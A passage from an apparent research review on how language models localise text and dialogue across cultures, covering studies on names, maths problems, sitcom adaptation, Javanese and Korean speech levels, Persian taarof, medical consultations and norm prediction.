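A cue that changes a model's responses more doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* compared models' answers to opinion surveys with those of real Americans from eight groups. Introducing a persona by a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia", gave a closer match than stating the group, and led to less stereotyped self-descriptions. In CAPRI, however, stating the country worked best for units of measurement. Knowing a person's group doesn't determine their opinions the way knowing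 the country determines the units.

The language of a conversation is another strong cue. Miao and colleagues translated 63 of their chats about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese, and tested the largest Qwen model on them. The model could identify the country from the language almost every time, and it chose the local currency more often than in English. It still gave US dollars in 29% of cases when language was the only cue, and in 5% when the chat also had two local cues.

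*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026), the study closest to manners, compares the effect of language with that of a stated identity. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 600 online forum questions about problems with family, friends, partners and colleagues in two ways. In the first, the model read and answered the question in one of twelve languages, and the researchers had the answer translated into English. In the second, the model read and answered the question in English as a "native speaker" of that language.

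One question concerned a boyfriend who always responds to criticism with "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 worked in Korean, it suggested a reply that explained the hurt and expressed hope that he wouldn't take the feedback as an attack. When it wrote in English under the persona of a native Korean speaker, it suggested telling him to take responsibility. Across the study, the persona answers used more friendly and positive words but were less formal, less concrete and less attentive to the other person's feelings. When the models had to pick a course of action, the persona version favoured confrontation more and indirect approaches, such as mediation or compromise, less.

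Some of the difference in tone could come from translation, because only the answers written in other languages were translated before GPT-4o rated them. Translation explains the difference in choice of action less well, because there the model picked from three options. The gaps in concreteness and attention to feelings were smaller for Japanese, Korean and Chinese than for several European languages.

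If a developer generates a dialogue in English between "native Korean speakers" and then translates it, the characters may therefore handle conflict differently than they would in a dialogue generated in Korean. Won and Hu didn't compare either version with advice from Korean speakers, so we don't know which is closer to how Koreans would handle the boyfriend.

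## How far do models change a text when asked to localise it?

In the experiments on names, places and personas, researchers chose the cultural cues and recorded how the model responded. Developers can also ask a model to adapt a finished text for another country. The model then selects what to replace, and its replacements show which parts of the text it treats as cultural.

Suchdev and Lovato (2026), in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, audited such choices in maths problems for schoolchildren. They picked 60 English problems with many names, foods, sports and other local details. The mid-2025 versions of Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro put each problem into seven languages: Hindi, Bengali and Punjabi for pupils in India, Sindhi and Urdu for Pakistan, and Sicilian and Italian for Italy. The prompt told the model to act as a primary school teacher in that country, translate the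 problem and adapt it to the pupils' cultural context, without explaining what that involved.

The English problems contain 309 items that a model might adapt, which gives 6,489 comparisons across seven languages and three models. In one problem, the tooth fairy pays Sharon in dollars for her lost teeth. Claude's Sicilian version changes Sharon to Carmela and dollars to euros, so both items count as localised. It keeps the tooth fairy, which counts as preserved. A model could also make an item more general, swap it for a different kind of thing or leave it out.

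All three models made the same type of change in 62.5% of cases, but used the same wording in only 33.5%. When adapting "Sarah" for Italian pupils, for example, they might all replace the name, but one might choose Giulia, another Sofia and the third Chiara. The 33.5% includes items that all three models kept, which match automatically, so they agreed on a replacement even less often.

Suchdev and Lovato conclude that choosing a model is a cultural decision. Some differences between models do look stable, since Claude localised the most and GPT-4.1 preserved the most in all seven languages. The differences in wording are harder to interpret, because each model adapted each problem only once per language, at a setting that lets the wording vary from run to run. Two runs of Claude might also have differed, with one producing Giulia and the other Sofia.

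### Names change and roles stay

The models replaced some kinds of item almost every time and others hardly ever.

| Kind of item | Localised | Preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Personal names | 96% | 4% |
| Currency names | 94% | 0% |
| Foods | 87% | 8% |
| Units of measurement | 38% | 45% |
| Occupations | 30% | 52% |
| Life events, such as weddings | 4% | 93% |
| Roles, such as student | 1% | 99% |

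Keeping a wedding is often right, since people marry in both Punjab and Palermo. But the weddings may differ in who hosts, who pays and what the guests bring, and a label for the word "wedding" can't record those differences. Suchdev and Lovato chose not to judge whether a change was appropriate, so the table only describes what the models did.

The audit also reports that the models kept "third-graders" everywhere, although Italian pupils are in *terza elementare* and Indian pupils in Standard 3. This finding is less certain because the researchers compared items partly through Google's translations back into English. Google could easily turn *terza elementare* into "third grade", making a correct Italian term look American. Neither annotator knew Bengali, Italian or Sicilian, though colleagues helped with doubtful cases.

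### A festival with the wrong custom

The clearest error was in some Urdu and Sindhi versions, which turned an Easter egg hunt into an egg-hunting competition on Eid, the Muslim festival. The model replaced the festival but kept the egg hunt, which isn't an Eid tradition, so pupils read about a custom that nobody around them keeps.

Suchdev and Lovato also found that the models priced things in taka, the currency of Bangladesh, in 77 of 101 cases in the Bengali problems, although the prompt specified pupils in India. They count this as placing pupils in the wrong country. But *taka* is also the ordinary Bengali word for the Indian rupee and appears in the Bengali text on Indian banknotes. Many of the 77 cases may therefore be correct, and only other details, such as the currency symbol, could show which currency was meant.

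One Bengali version replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", the national anthem of Bangladesh. This is a better sign that the language influenced the model more than the stated country did, though the song's author, Rabindranath Tagore, came from Calcutta and Indian Bengalis also know the song.

### How adaptation narrows the range

A model can choose a suitable name every time and still choose the same few names. Suchdev and Lovato measured this with Shannon entropy, which is higher when a set contains many different values in even proportions:

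*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of items with value *i*, and the result is in bits. Suppose eight English problems have eight characters with different names. Each name has a share of 1/8, so *H* is 3 bits. A model adapts the problems for India and calls four characters Rohan, two Priya, one Aarav and one Meera. Then

*H* = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits

The difference is −1.25 bits. The set's variety has fallen from that of eight equally common names (2³) to that of about 3.4 (2^1.75).

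Entropy fell in all 21 combinations of language and model, by 0.06 to 0.30 bits when averaged across the kinds of item. The 95% confidence interval for the change was entirely below zero in 19 of them, all but Gemini's Italian and Sicilian versions.

Diversity changed little for most kinds of item, but for personal names it fell by 2.64 bits, equivalent to having about a sixth as many equally common names. If the overall average weights all 26 categories equally, as seems likely from the figures, names account for about half of its fall.

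Some of the remainder may not be a loss of culture. The entropy of money terms fell by about 0.9 bits in the Urdu and Sindhi versions, which could happen if they use "rupees" wherever the English had "$" or "dollars". The entropy of life events fell by 0.59 bits even though the models preserved 93% of them. Back-translation could explain that if Google rendered two different expressions with the same English word.

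Models also use a narrow range of names when nobody asks them to localise. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories in English, Spanish, French and German. On average, a model gave more than a fifth of its characters the same name. In French, 16.6% of characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of French babies. In the other three languages, none of the models' five most common names were among the five most common in the civil register.

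Frequency in the training data doesn't fully explain such favourites. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examined why models keep writing about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. It looked at the 78,958 stories in the later training of OLMo 3, an open model. Only 3.8% of them contained any of 11 unusual words typical of these tales, yet those stories strongly shaped what the model wrote.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues use a measure of concentration that is easier to read than entropy, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name:

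*C* = Σ *c*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

where *c*ᵢ is the number of characters with name *i* and *N* is the total. For the eight Indian characters, *C* = (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (8 × 7) = 0.25, compared with 0 for the originals.

Forbidding the 20 names a model used most reduced the concentration, but the model then used other names heavily, such as Hemlock, and invented many. In German, the share of characters with a name from the register dropped from 43% to 9%. In a better method, the model wrote each story with placeholders and then suggested five sets of names, and a program chose a set that avoided names already in heavy use. This cut the average chance of a match from 7.3% to 0.4% and kept the share of real names close to its original level, but required processing 3.3 times as much text.

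That method is slot filling with a running count. Developers who want realistic variety could also draw names from a population register in proportion to how common they are. This is easy with a scenario template, whereas a general request to localise leaves the model to choose names by default.

### Billy's DVDs at Diwali

DIWALI, the study behind the list of Indian cultural items, includes a problem in which Billy sells DVDs and has eight customers on Tuesday. In Llama 3.1 8B's localised version, Rohan sells CDs to eight customers on Diwali. The customers still buy the same number of discs, and nothing they do relates to the festival.

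Sahoo and colleagues call this surface adaptation. Deeper adaptation would link an event to what people do during it, such as pandal hopping, the Bengali custom of going from one temporary shrine to the next during Durga Puja. Their analysis rests on a few examples from small models, and they give a mark for changing the event even though the event is Tuesday, which needs no localising. Gemma 2 9B lost that mark because it kept Tuesday, while Mistral 7B earned it by writing "Tuesdays (Til-lakshadhi)", though Til-lakshadhi isn't the name of any well-known festival.

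Another problem describes a contest to eat fruit roll-ups, which are flat strips of dried fruit that children unroll. Three models each replaced them with an Indian food that doesn't fit the action. Llama 3.1 8B used jam-filled parathas and Mistral 7B used jalebis, which are fried spirals soaked in syrup, and in both versions the contestants still "unroll" them. Gemma changed the verb to "unwrap", but its contestants eat laddoos, which are round sweets, in a block two wide and 24 long.

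Sahoo and colleagues also mapped each replacement to a state. The foods that Gemma 2 2B chose came mostly from Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh, Maharashtra and Punjab, and none came from the northeastern states. Only about 4% of Indians live in the northeast, so even a representative selection would include few of its dishes. But the other 16 categories, such as clothing and dance, had similar regional gaps.

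### What maths problems can show about conversation

Maths problems are good evidence about which items a model replaces, how varied its replacements are and whether they belong to the right place. A model that gives half the pupils in its maths problems the same name will probably do the same with the speakers in a set of dialogues.

Adapted maths word problems provide almost no evidence about manners. The characters rarely speak, so there are no greetings, refusals or forms of address, and the audit has no categories for them. The task also discourages deeper changes because the arithmetic must stay the same. If a host insists that each guest take another helping, the answer changes. A model may leave the situation unchanged to preserve the arithmetic, so this doesn't establish that it would change a conversation equally little.

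### *Friends* in Mumbai

Replacing one reference with another is riskier in dialogue, because later lines depend on earlier ones. *Translating Across Cultures* (Singh, Patidar and Vig, 2024) is the main study of this, though it is now dated. It tested how three Llama models adapted 1,110 conversations from the American sitcom *Friends* for Indian viewers. The text stayed in English, which is called intralingual adaptation. Three Indian annotators had marked 3,192 references that would seem foreign, such as Thanksgiving and cheesecake.

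Llama 2 70B changed 45% of the marked references, while Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B changed about 80%. Another model, Mixtral, scored the results from 1 to 5. The Llama 3 models scored higher than Llama 2 for localisation (4.36 and 4.44, against 3.53) but lower for naturalness (3.97 and 4.05, against 4.32) and for preserving the original content. Mixtral's ratings tracked human ratings reasonably well on 100 dialogues, though all of them came from Llama 2.

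Some replacements worked. "Dehydrated Japanese noodles under fluorescent lights" became Maggi, India's best-known instant noodles, under the streetlights. Others made no sense in context. When Paul struggles to say what has happened since his wife left, Monica asks if he wants to spell it out with noodles. Two models changed the noodles to naan, a flatbread, and the third changed them to gulab jamun, balls of dough in syrup.

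A replacement can also make sense within its sentence but remove the reason for saying it. In one scene, Joey wishes everyone a happy Hanukkah, explaining that the only candles in the flat come from Chandler's old roommate, who was Jewish. Llama 3 70B changed the roommate to a Hindu, the candles to *diyas* (small oil lamps) and the festival to Diwali. Most Indians are Hindu, so the roommate's religion no longer explains why the flat has unexpected lamps.

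The models did change the characters' behaviour in places. Llama 3 8B replaced "You had sex, didn't you?" with "You got married, didn't you?" This avoids a sensitive subject, but Monica's friend now learns of the wedding by guessing and then asks who the groom is. The change isn't norm transfer, because the prompt asked the models to adapt taboo subjects and gave an example in which a couple's kiss became a handshake.

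### Newer work on dialogue

Current models make fewer mistakes like the naan one. Vasselli and colleagues (2025) generated conversations from dialogue act scripts, and raters found them more coherent than professional translations. But variety was still a problem. The speakers were a man and a woman in 88% of the conversations, and attempts to correct this failed.

Reviewers in *DialogPII* (2026) found similar strengths and weaknesses in dialogues that Gemini 2.5 Pro had localised from a British setting to ten other language settings. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated fluency 4.3 on average and the localisation of named entities 4.2, but the variety of names and entities only 3.5. The same surnames, hospitals and districts recurred across the dialogues.

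The reviewers also commented that greetings, ways of telling the time and address formats often followed English habits, and that characters in some Arabic dialogues drank alcohol in ways that seemed out of place. These details remained even though Gemini was instructed to replace habits that would be unusual in the target city.

*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) works in the other direction, adapting Chinese conversations between users and companion chatbots into 10,780 English ones. Each English conversation keeps the original's persona, the list of things the user may reveal and the label for what each turn does. For example, if a Chinese user takes ten turns to mention a divorce, the English-speaking user does too. The English sounded close to native, but the quality check covered only how natural the language was, so it would not have caught users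 confiding at a pace that doesn't suit English speakers.

### Instructions that keep the change shallow

Researchers often want adapted texts to match the originals line by line, because matched pairs are easy to compare. *Cultivar* (2026), a translation benchmark, prompts a model to localise sentences by rephrasing the named entities while keeping the grammar, tone and length as close as possible to the original. The *Friends* prompt required one adapted line for every original line, from the same speaker. That rule prevents the model from adding an exchange, such as a polite first refusal of food.

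Checks on the output can have the same narrow focus. In *MET* (2026), a project on moral reasoning, GPT-4o mostly translated descriptions of dilemmas directly, so the researchers chose Qwen3-32B, which adapted them more. People then corrected its versions, and the researchers translated them back into English to catch leftovers such as an American company name. An American assumption about what a daughter owes her parents would be harder to catch this way, because it may not appear as a specific word or name.

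Looser instructions would let models change manners, but the models may do it badly. *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Evaluating Cultural Reasoning in LLMs* tests models on about 4,900 pairs of sentences containing 1,098 different cultural items, some of which concern norms and beliefs. Leading models were consistently weak at spotting and adapting items of social etiquette. A developer who wants the etiquette to change will probably have to mark where it occurs, as the Indian annotators did for cheesecake.

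## Do generated conversations follow local rules of address and politeness?

In some languages, such as Javanese and Korean, speakers choose word forms that show respect or familiarity in almost every sentence, so a program can check whether a generated character has used the right ones. Other rules govern how a speaker should respond, for example by refusing an offer that the other person expects them to refuse. These are harder to check, because a politely worded reply can still break them.

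### Javanese speech levels

Javanese has about 98 million speakers and four main speech levels. *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?* (Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the levels with four versions of one sentence about a woman called Srini eating pecel (vegetables in peanut sauce) from a leaf plate.

| Level | "Eats" | "Her plate" | Typical listener |
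|---|---|---|---|
| Ngoko | *mangan* | *ajange* | An equal or someone of lower status |
| Ngoko alus | *dhahar* | *ambenge* | Someone of slightly higher status |
| Krama | *nedha* | *ajangipun* | Someone of higher status, or a stranger |
| Krama alus | *dhahar* | *ambengipun* | Someone of much higher status |

The ending on the word for "plate" depends on the listener (-*e* is familiar and -*ipun* is formal), while the verb *dhahar* honours the person eating. Two friends who normally speak ngoko therefore use ngoko alus when one asks what the other's father ate. *LoraxBench* (2025), a set of tests for Indonesian languages, notes that the wrong level can seem impolite or awkward.

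Farhansyah and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios, each with two roles, a situation and a note of who has the higher status. When a grandchild hands a grandmother her glasses, for example, the child should speak krama alus and the grandmother ngoko. Seven models wrote one line for each speaker, and a small model that the researchers had trained to recognise these Javanese speech levels graded the lines. The grader had labelled 95.7% of its test sentences correctly, most of which came from a dictionary of the speech levels.

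GPT-4o used the expected level in 43.1% of the first speakers' lines and 60.0% of the second speakers'. A program that ignored the roles and always wrote ngoko would do about as well, scoring 43.1% and 60.6%, because ngoko was the expected level for 69 of the 160 first speakers and 97 of the 160 second speakers. No model beat 60.6% for the second speaker. The best result for the first speaker, 48.8% from the Southeast Asian model Sailor2 8B, was only nine lines better than always writing ngoko.

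The models mostly wrote ngoko, probably because it predominates in the Javanese text used to train them, but they sometimes wrote respectful lines. In one of Gemini 1.5 Pro's conversations, a grandfather tells his grandchild in ngoko to study hard, and the child answers with *inggih*, *kula* and *badhe*, the polite words for "yes", "I" and "will". Adding guidelines on when to use each level did not consistently help. Unlike the SEADialogues prompt, these prompts stated the speakers' relationship, so a lack of that information can't explain the low scores.

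All seven models are now old. Their lines also contained Indonesian words and grammatical mistakes, so the grader was probably less accurate on them than on dictionary sentences. Native speakers might not score 100% either. *One Country, 700+ Languages* (2022), an overview of language technology in Indonesia, reports that not every Javanese speaker understands krama and that the number who can use it is declining. In some families, it may be realistic for a teenager to answer a parent in ngoko.

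### Korean speech levels

Korean speakers mark their relationship to the listener on the verb. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) lists six speech styles, two of which are falling out of use. In *LoCar*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) tested voice assistants for cars on the three most common styles. "There isn't any" is *eopseo* in the *hae* style, used with close friends and family; *eopseoyo* in the *haeyo* style, used for polite everyday talk; and *eopseumnida* in the *hapsyo* style, used with strangers and in formal announcements.

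The researchers told 11 models, including GPT-5.1 and six from Korean developers, which speech style to use. The models were generally polite but often confused *haeyo* with *hapsyo*. The test therefore measured whether the models could keep to a given style, not whether they could choose one to suit a relationship.

Model judges confused the same two styles. Jeong and colleagues tested eight judges on 54 replies that were supposed to be in *hapsyo*, of which people accepted 21. Three judges agreed with people 39% of the time, the same as if they had accepted every reply. GPT-5 mini agreed 48% of the time. Jeong and colleagues then added a program that rejects replies with verb endings from the wrong style. Average agreement across all three styles rose from 0.69 to 0.94, and GPT-5 mini's agreement on *hapsyo* rose to 1.00. The researchers designed the program after seeing the judges' mistakes,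 apparently on the same sample, so it may be less accurate on new text.

A developer could easily run a similar check on generated Korean dialogue. It would confirm that a character spoke *hapsyo*, but not that *hapsyo* suited the listener. People can also disagree about whether it did. In *The Shape of Power* (2026), native speakers who annotated French and Egyptian Arabic film dialogue largely agreed on observable facts about the characters and setting, but much less on who held power over whom. Where people read the relationship differently, a scenario template has to specify it before anyone can call a form of address wrong.

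Models seem to prefer formal Korean when nobody specifies a style. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Kim and Lee, 2026), a study of how to detect machine-written Korean, reports that models often reduce the speech levels to a single formal one. In one example, GPT-4o revised two human-written sentences and changed their endings from *haeyo* to *hapsyo*. The evidence comes from essays, abstracts and newspaper editorials, where a formal style is more natural than it is between friends, but it suggests that the default level of politeness varies by language. A model may make a Javanese pupil sound too familiar with a teacher and two Korean friends sound too stiff with each other.

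### Persian taarof

Taarof is a system of ritual politeness in which Persian speakers make offers they may not expect the other person to accept, and refuse things they may want. A guest offered food refuses it, then refuses again when the host repeats the offer. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) describes this as a three-round ritual that any child raised in Iran recognises. People also use taarof when they play down a compliment, give up the better seat or insist on paying a bill.

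*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 450 role-play scenarios. Each scenario gives a place, two roles, a situation and the other person's opening line, and the model replies in character. About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof, and in the rest it would be inappropriate. In one of the latter, an employee brings a traditional drink to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, who would seem disrespectful by declining.

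GPT-4 judged whether each reply met a written expectation, such as "decline at first". Its verdicts matched human verdicts in 94% of a sample of 50. The researchers also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, 11 in each of three groups. Heritage speakers are people who learned Persian through their families, typically outside Iran.

| Who replied | Correct when taarof is expected | Correct when it is out of place |
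|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people from outside the culture. Their high scores in the last column are weak evidence of cultural knowledge, because a model that always replies directly would score well there with no knowledge of taarof. The first column is more informative, because in those cases Persian manners differ from the models' default.

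The five models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were superseded long ago, but newer models have had trouble with Iranian norms too. In *TARAZ* (2026), a set of short-answer tests in Persian, GPT-5 and Claude Opus led on two tests of cultural knowledge, but every model struggled with questions about Iranian social norms. Those questions test whether a model can describe a norm, which doesn't show whether the characters it writes would follow it.

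### When polite words break the norm

In one of the taarof scenarios, a taxi driver in Iran tells a passenger at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." The driver makes the offer as a courtesy and expects to be paid. A passenger who replies, "That's very kind, thank you so much!" has accepted a free ride, and the driver can't ask for the fare without taking back the offer. In many countries, the same reply would be a good one.

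When a driver in Iran offers a free ride, the passenger is expected to decline and insist on paying. This reply contradicts the driver, so a judge that rewards agreement and thanks might score it lower than a reply that accepts the offer and leaves the driver unpaid. To score the replies correctly, a judge has to account for what the offer means in Iran as well as how the reply sounds.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues found that a program that rates politeness labelled 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of its replies met Persian expectations in situations that called for taarof.

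A reply can also be correct for the wrong reason. When a woman offers to pay for dinner, taarof requires her friend to insist on paying, whether the friend is a man or a woman. GPT-4o insisted, but explained that it was customary for the man to pay, although nobody had said its character was a man. In scenarios that differed only in the other person's gender, GPT-4o followed taarof 43.6% of the time when that person was a woman and 30.9% when that person was a man. Some of its apparent knowledge of taarof may therefore be an assumption about how men treat women.

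### Doctors and patients in India and the United States

Manners also affect who talks most in a conversation, who asks the questions and who may interrupt. Shailya and colleagues measured these patterns in medical consultations. Their Indian data are recordings of real consultations in Telugu and acted ones, mainly in Hindi, in which clinicians treated colleagues playing patients. They could not find recordings of real American consultations, so they used American dialogues that health professionals had written or acted.

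Gemini 3.7 Flash generated 160 consultations in each of English, Hindi and Telugu. The prompts specified an American clinic for English and an Indian one for Hindi and Telugu. They included an instruction to show culturally appropriate behaviour, without describing it. GPT-5.1 labelled most of the features. On a sample of 30 conversations, its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators (kappa between 0.80 and 0.85).

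| Feature | Real Telugu | Generated Telugu | Acted Hindi | Generated Hindi | Written American | Generated American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's words per patient's word | 0.79 | 2.59 | 0.89 | 2.47 | 2.06 | 2.67 |
| Doctor gives orders or asks closed questions | 58% | 22% | 62% | 28% | 20% | 24% |
| Doctor interrupts | 23% | ~0% | 12% | ~0% | ~0% | ~0% |
| Doctor expresses empathy | 3% | 41% | 4% | 38% | 18% | 32% |
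| Patient's answer runs on past the question | 59% | 8% | 48% | 14% | 24% | 16% |
| Patient agrees without asking anything | 72% | 15% | 64% | 17% | 18% | 20% |
| Patient says "sir", "doctor" or similar | 17% | 36% | 16% | 33% | 2% | 12% |

In the real and acted Indian consultations, patients talk more than doctors, but the doctor controls the conversation with short questions and interrupts when the patient digresses. The generated Indian doctors say about two and a half times as much as their patients, explain at length and offer comfort unprompted. Their patients give tidy, confident answers. An acted Hindi patient complains that his head is splitting, while a generated one describes his breathing and heartbeat in formal words derived from Sanskrit.

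The model reproduced the languages, some mixing with English and the habit of addressing the doctor respectfully. But generated Indian patients say "sir" or "doctor" about twice as often as the real and acted ones, yet are far less likely to accept what the doctor says without a question. Some generated doctors call patients "brother", "sister" or "son" when the word doesn't fit the patient's age or gender. Adaptation can therefore be superficial in manners as well as in food and names, when a model adds a respectful word but doesn't change how the patient and doctor relate to each other.

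These figures fit the drift towards American patterns that Shailya and colleagues report. But all the American dialogues were composed or acted, so the generated ones may partly resemble scripts in general. Interruptions, for example, are rare in any dialogue written out in complete turns. Acting can't explain the whole difference, since the acted Hindi consultations are much closer to the real Telugu ones than to the American ones.

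How the doctor spoke also depended on whether one model wrote both roles. In the Indian consultations, 37–38% of the doctor's turns were directive when one model wrote the whole conversation, compared with 18–24% when separate models played doctor and patient. With separate models, the doctors also expressed empathy even more often. The generated conversations exaggerated gender differences as well. In them, Indian women asked for reassurance more often than men by 14 percentage points, whereas the differences in the real recordings were small or went the other way.

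Some of these features are common in practice but are not what people want. Earlier research cited by Shailya and colleagues found that Indian patients complained of having too little time for explanations. Software that takes notes during consultations needs training data with interruptions and rambling answers because it will encounter them, but a chatbot that gives medical advice has no reason to copy a hurried doctor.

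### Norms for the AI itself

This difference between a character's manners and a chatbot's matches the distinction in *Cultural Compass* between norms for people and norms for AI systems. Cheng and colleagues also classify each norm by its culture and situation, whether it governs behaviour, belief or language, whether its wording prescribes or describes, and whether law or social pressure enforces it.

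A Singaporean norm that one must address the eldest person in a household politely applies between people. A Canadian norm against raising someone's wealth, relationships or politics uninvited also applies to a chatbot talking to a user. People may also expect more deference from an AI system than from a person. Whether the Korean car assistant should use *haeyo* or *hapsyo* therefore depends on how an AI system should address a person, while the Javanese grandchild's choice of speech level depends on norms between people.

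Cheng and colleagues generated 40 prompts for each norm and named the country in half of the prompts. They used one model to identify the norms relevant to each prompt and another to judge whether the chatbot's answer violated them. An answer violated a norm between people if it misled the user about the norm or encouraged the user to break it, and a norm for AI systems if the chatbot itself treated the user wrongly.

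| Model | Between people, no country named | Between people, country named | AI to person, no country named | AI to person, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

All three models violated fewer norms for Western countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China and South Korea. The overall violation rates are much lower than the failure rates for taarof, but the two tests measure different things. Bland advice passes this test, as it does with the taboo lists in CultureConverse, whereas the taxi passenger in the taarof test has to either accept the ride or refuse it.

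Cheng and colleagues present the figures as a demonstration and say that human experts still need to check the judges. Existing norm collections also contain few norms written for AI systems, so the last two columns mostly measure a chatbot against human etiquette. None of the figures measures how characters in a generated dialogue treat each other.

### Setting, language or instruction?

Naming the country had little consistent effect in that test. It reduced Gemini's violations of interpersonal norms by six percentage points, left GPT-4o's unchanged and raised Claude's by three. GPT-4o's advice apparently became no more local when the model was told where the user's situation took place.

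The taarof experiment comes closer to measuring norm transfer, because the researchers removed only the words "in Iran" from the scenario. Where taarof was expected, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 hardly changed. Scores fell by 11.7 points for Llama 3 and by 4.5 for Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with further training on Persian text. The local setting therefore produced some compliance in the two small models and almost none in the larger ones. The researchers did not include a placebo, such as naming a different country, so even Llama 3's drop may not be specific to Iran.

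Translating the scenarios into Persian had a much larger effect. DeepSeek V3's score rose by 32 points (from 36.6% to 68.6%), GPT-4o's by 33.1 and Claude's by 25.2. The two small models gained 11 to 13 points. Persian text contains many examples of people exchanging these courtesies, and a translation may restore set phrases that English lacks. For example, Iranian taxi drivers often decline the fare by saying *ghābeli nadāre* (roughly "it's nothing"), which signals much more clearly than the English "Be my guest this time" that the passenger should insist on paying.

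Writing in the local language is not always enough to make a conversation follow local norms. The Javanese characters mostly used the wrong speech level when the scene called for respect, and the Indian consultations in Hindi and Telugu still had talkative, reassuring doctors. Shailya and colleagues did not generate Indian consultations in English, so their study can't separate the effect of the language from that of the setting. Persian may have helped with taarof because the model only had to give the right kind of reply, whereas Javanese also requires a separate vocabulary for each level.

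Explicit instruction produced mixed results for a similar reason. GPT-4o identified the speech level of only 53.5% of Javanese sentences and never correctly recognised ngoko alus, so guidelines on when to use that level could hardly have helped it. The Korean assistants had a simple instruction and could be polite, but they did not reliably produce the exact verb endings. With taarof, the words are easy, and adding 12 worked examples to the prompt, one for each topic, raised Llama 3's score from 37.2% to 57.6%.

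Training had the largest effect on taarof. Gohari Sadr and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on pairs of appropriate and inappropriate replies, a method called direct preference optimisation. On new scenarios that called for taarof, its correct replies rose from 29 out of 78 to 62 (79.5%), close to the native speakers' score. Where taarof was out of place, they rose slightly, from 17 out of 27 to 19, so the model had not just learned to refuse everything. General training on Persian text brought no such gain. Dorna, which had that training, scored 40.7% on the full set of taarof scenarios, about the same as the original Llama 3.

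## Do models lack knowledge of local norms, or fail to use it?

When a model writes a conversation in which a taxi passenger in Iran accepts a free ride, it may lack information about taarof, or it may have the information but not use it. A developer has to supply missing knowledge, whereas a well-chosen prompt can bring out knowledge the model already has.

Stating the norm helps whether the model lacks the knowledge or fails to use it, so a better test is an instruction that adds no information. In the invented barbecue experiment, the researcher could add a condition in which the model first writes down how people in Santiago treat arrival times, then writes the conversation. If the model knew the norm but wasn't using it, the share of conversations that follow it should rise from 42% (the result with Chilean names and food) towards 90% (the result with the norm stated). If the model didn't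 know the norm, the share should stay near 42%, or fall if it writes down a wrong one.

### Predicting what 90 societies find acceptable

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested directly whether models know local norms. It used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 150 scenarios were. Each scenario paired one of 15 everyday behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, with one of ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average ratings on a scale from −2.5 (least appropriate) to 2.5.

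The models made societies look too similar. For each scenario, the researchers calculated

compression = spread of the model's estimates across societies / spread of the survey averages

where the spread is the standard deviation and 1 means that the model's estimates vary as much as the real ratings. The four models averaged between 0.43 and 0.49. They also had a weak sense of which societies were stricter or more relaxed. The correlation between their estimates and the survey averages was only 0.23 to 0.33.

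The weak correlation is better evidence of missing knowledge than the low spread. Someone who knows little about how societies differ should guess close to the overall average. If estimates correlate with the truth at *r*, their squared error is smallest when they vary *r* times as much as the truth, or roughly a quarter to a third as much here. The models' estimates already varied more than that, so spreading them out further would have made them less accurate.

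The models distinguished societies fairly well on kissing and flirting, but poorly on talking and reading a newspaper. They were more accurate on behaviours that critics would call vulgar rather than inconsiderate or senseless. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about differences in what counts as vulgar. If so, models would have the least knowledge of ordinary manners that people seldom discuss.

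The researchers also repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the languages of the survey. This removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall, which is 1 minus the compression score. A model that scored 0.47 in English would rise to between 0.59 and 0.84. But the added variation was not always accurate. When the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages, the extra differences matched the survey better in only two of the four models. No model recovered the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic.

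Eriksson and colleagues caution that their results can't show whether the models have limited knowledge or fail to use what they know. The models had little room for recall because they had to answer with only a number, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ran without extended reasoning. Newer models that first describe a society's customs might do better.

### How much cultural material is in the training data?

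Models learn most of what they know in pretraining, from large amounts of web text. Developers then train them on smaller collections of instructions, preferred answers and reasoning problems. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a model called Command A to tag 5.6 million samples from different training stages for cultural content, subject and place.

| Stage | Dataset | Samples with cultural content |
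|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65.0% |
| Following instructions | Dolci Instruct | 12.1% |
| Learning preferred answers | UltraFeedback | 17.9% |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

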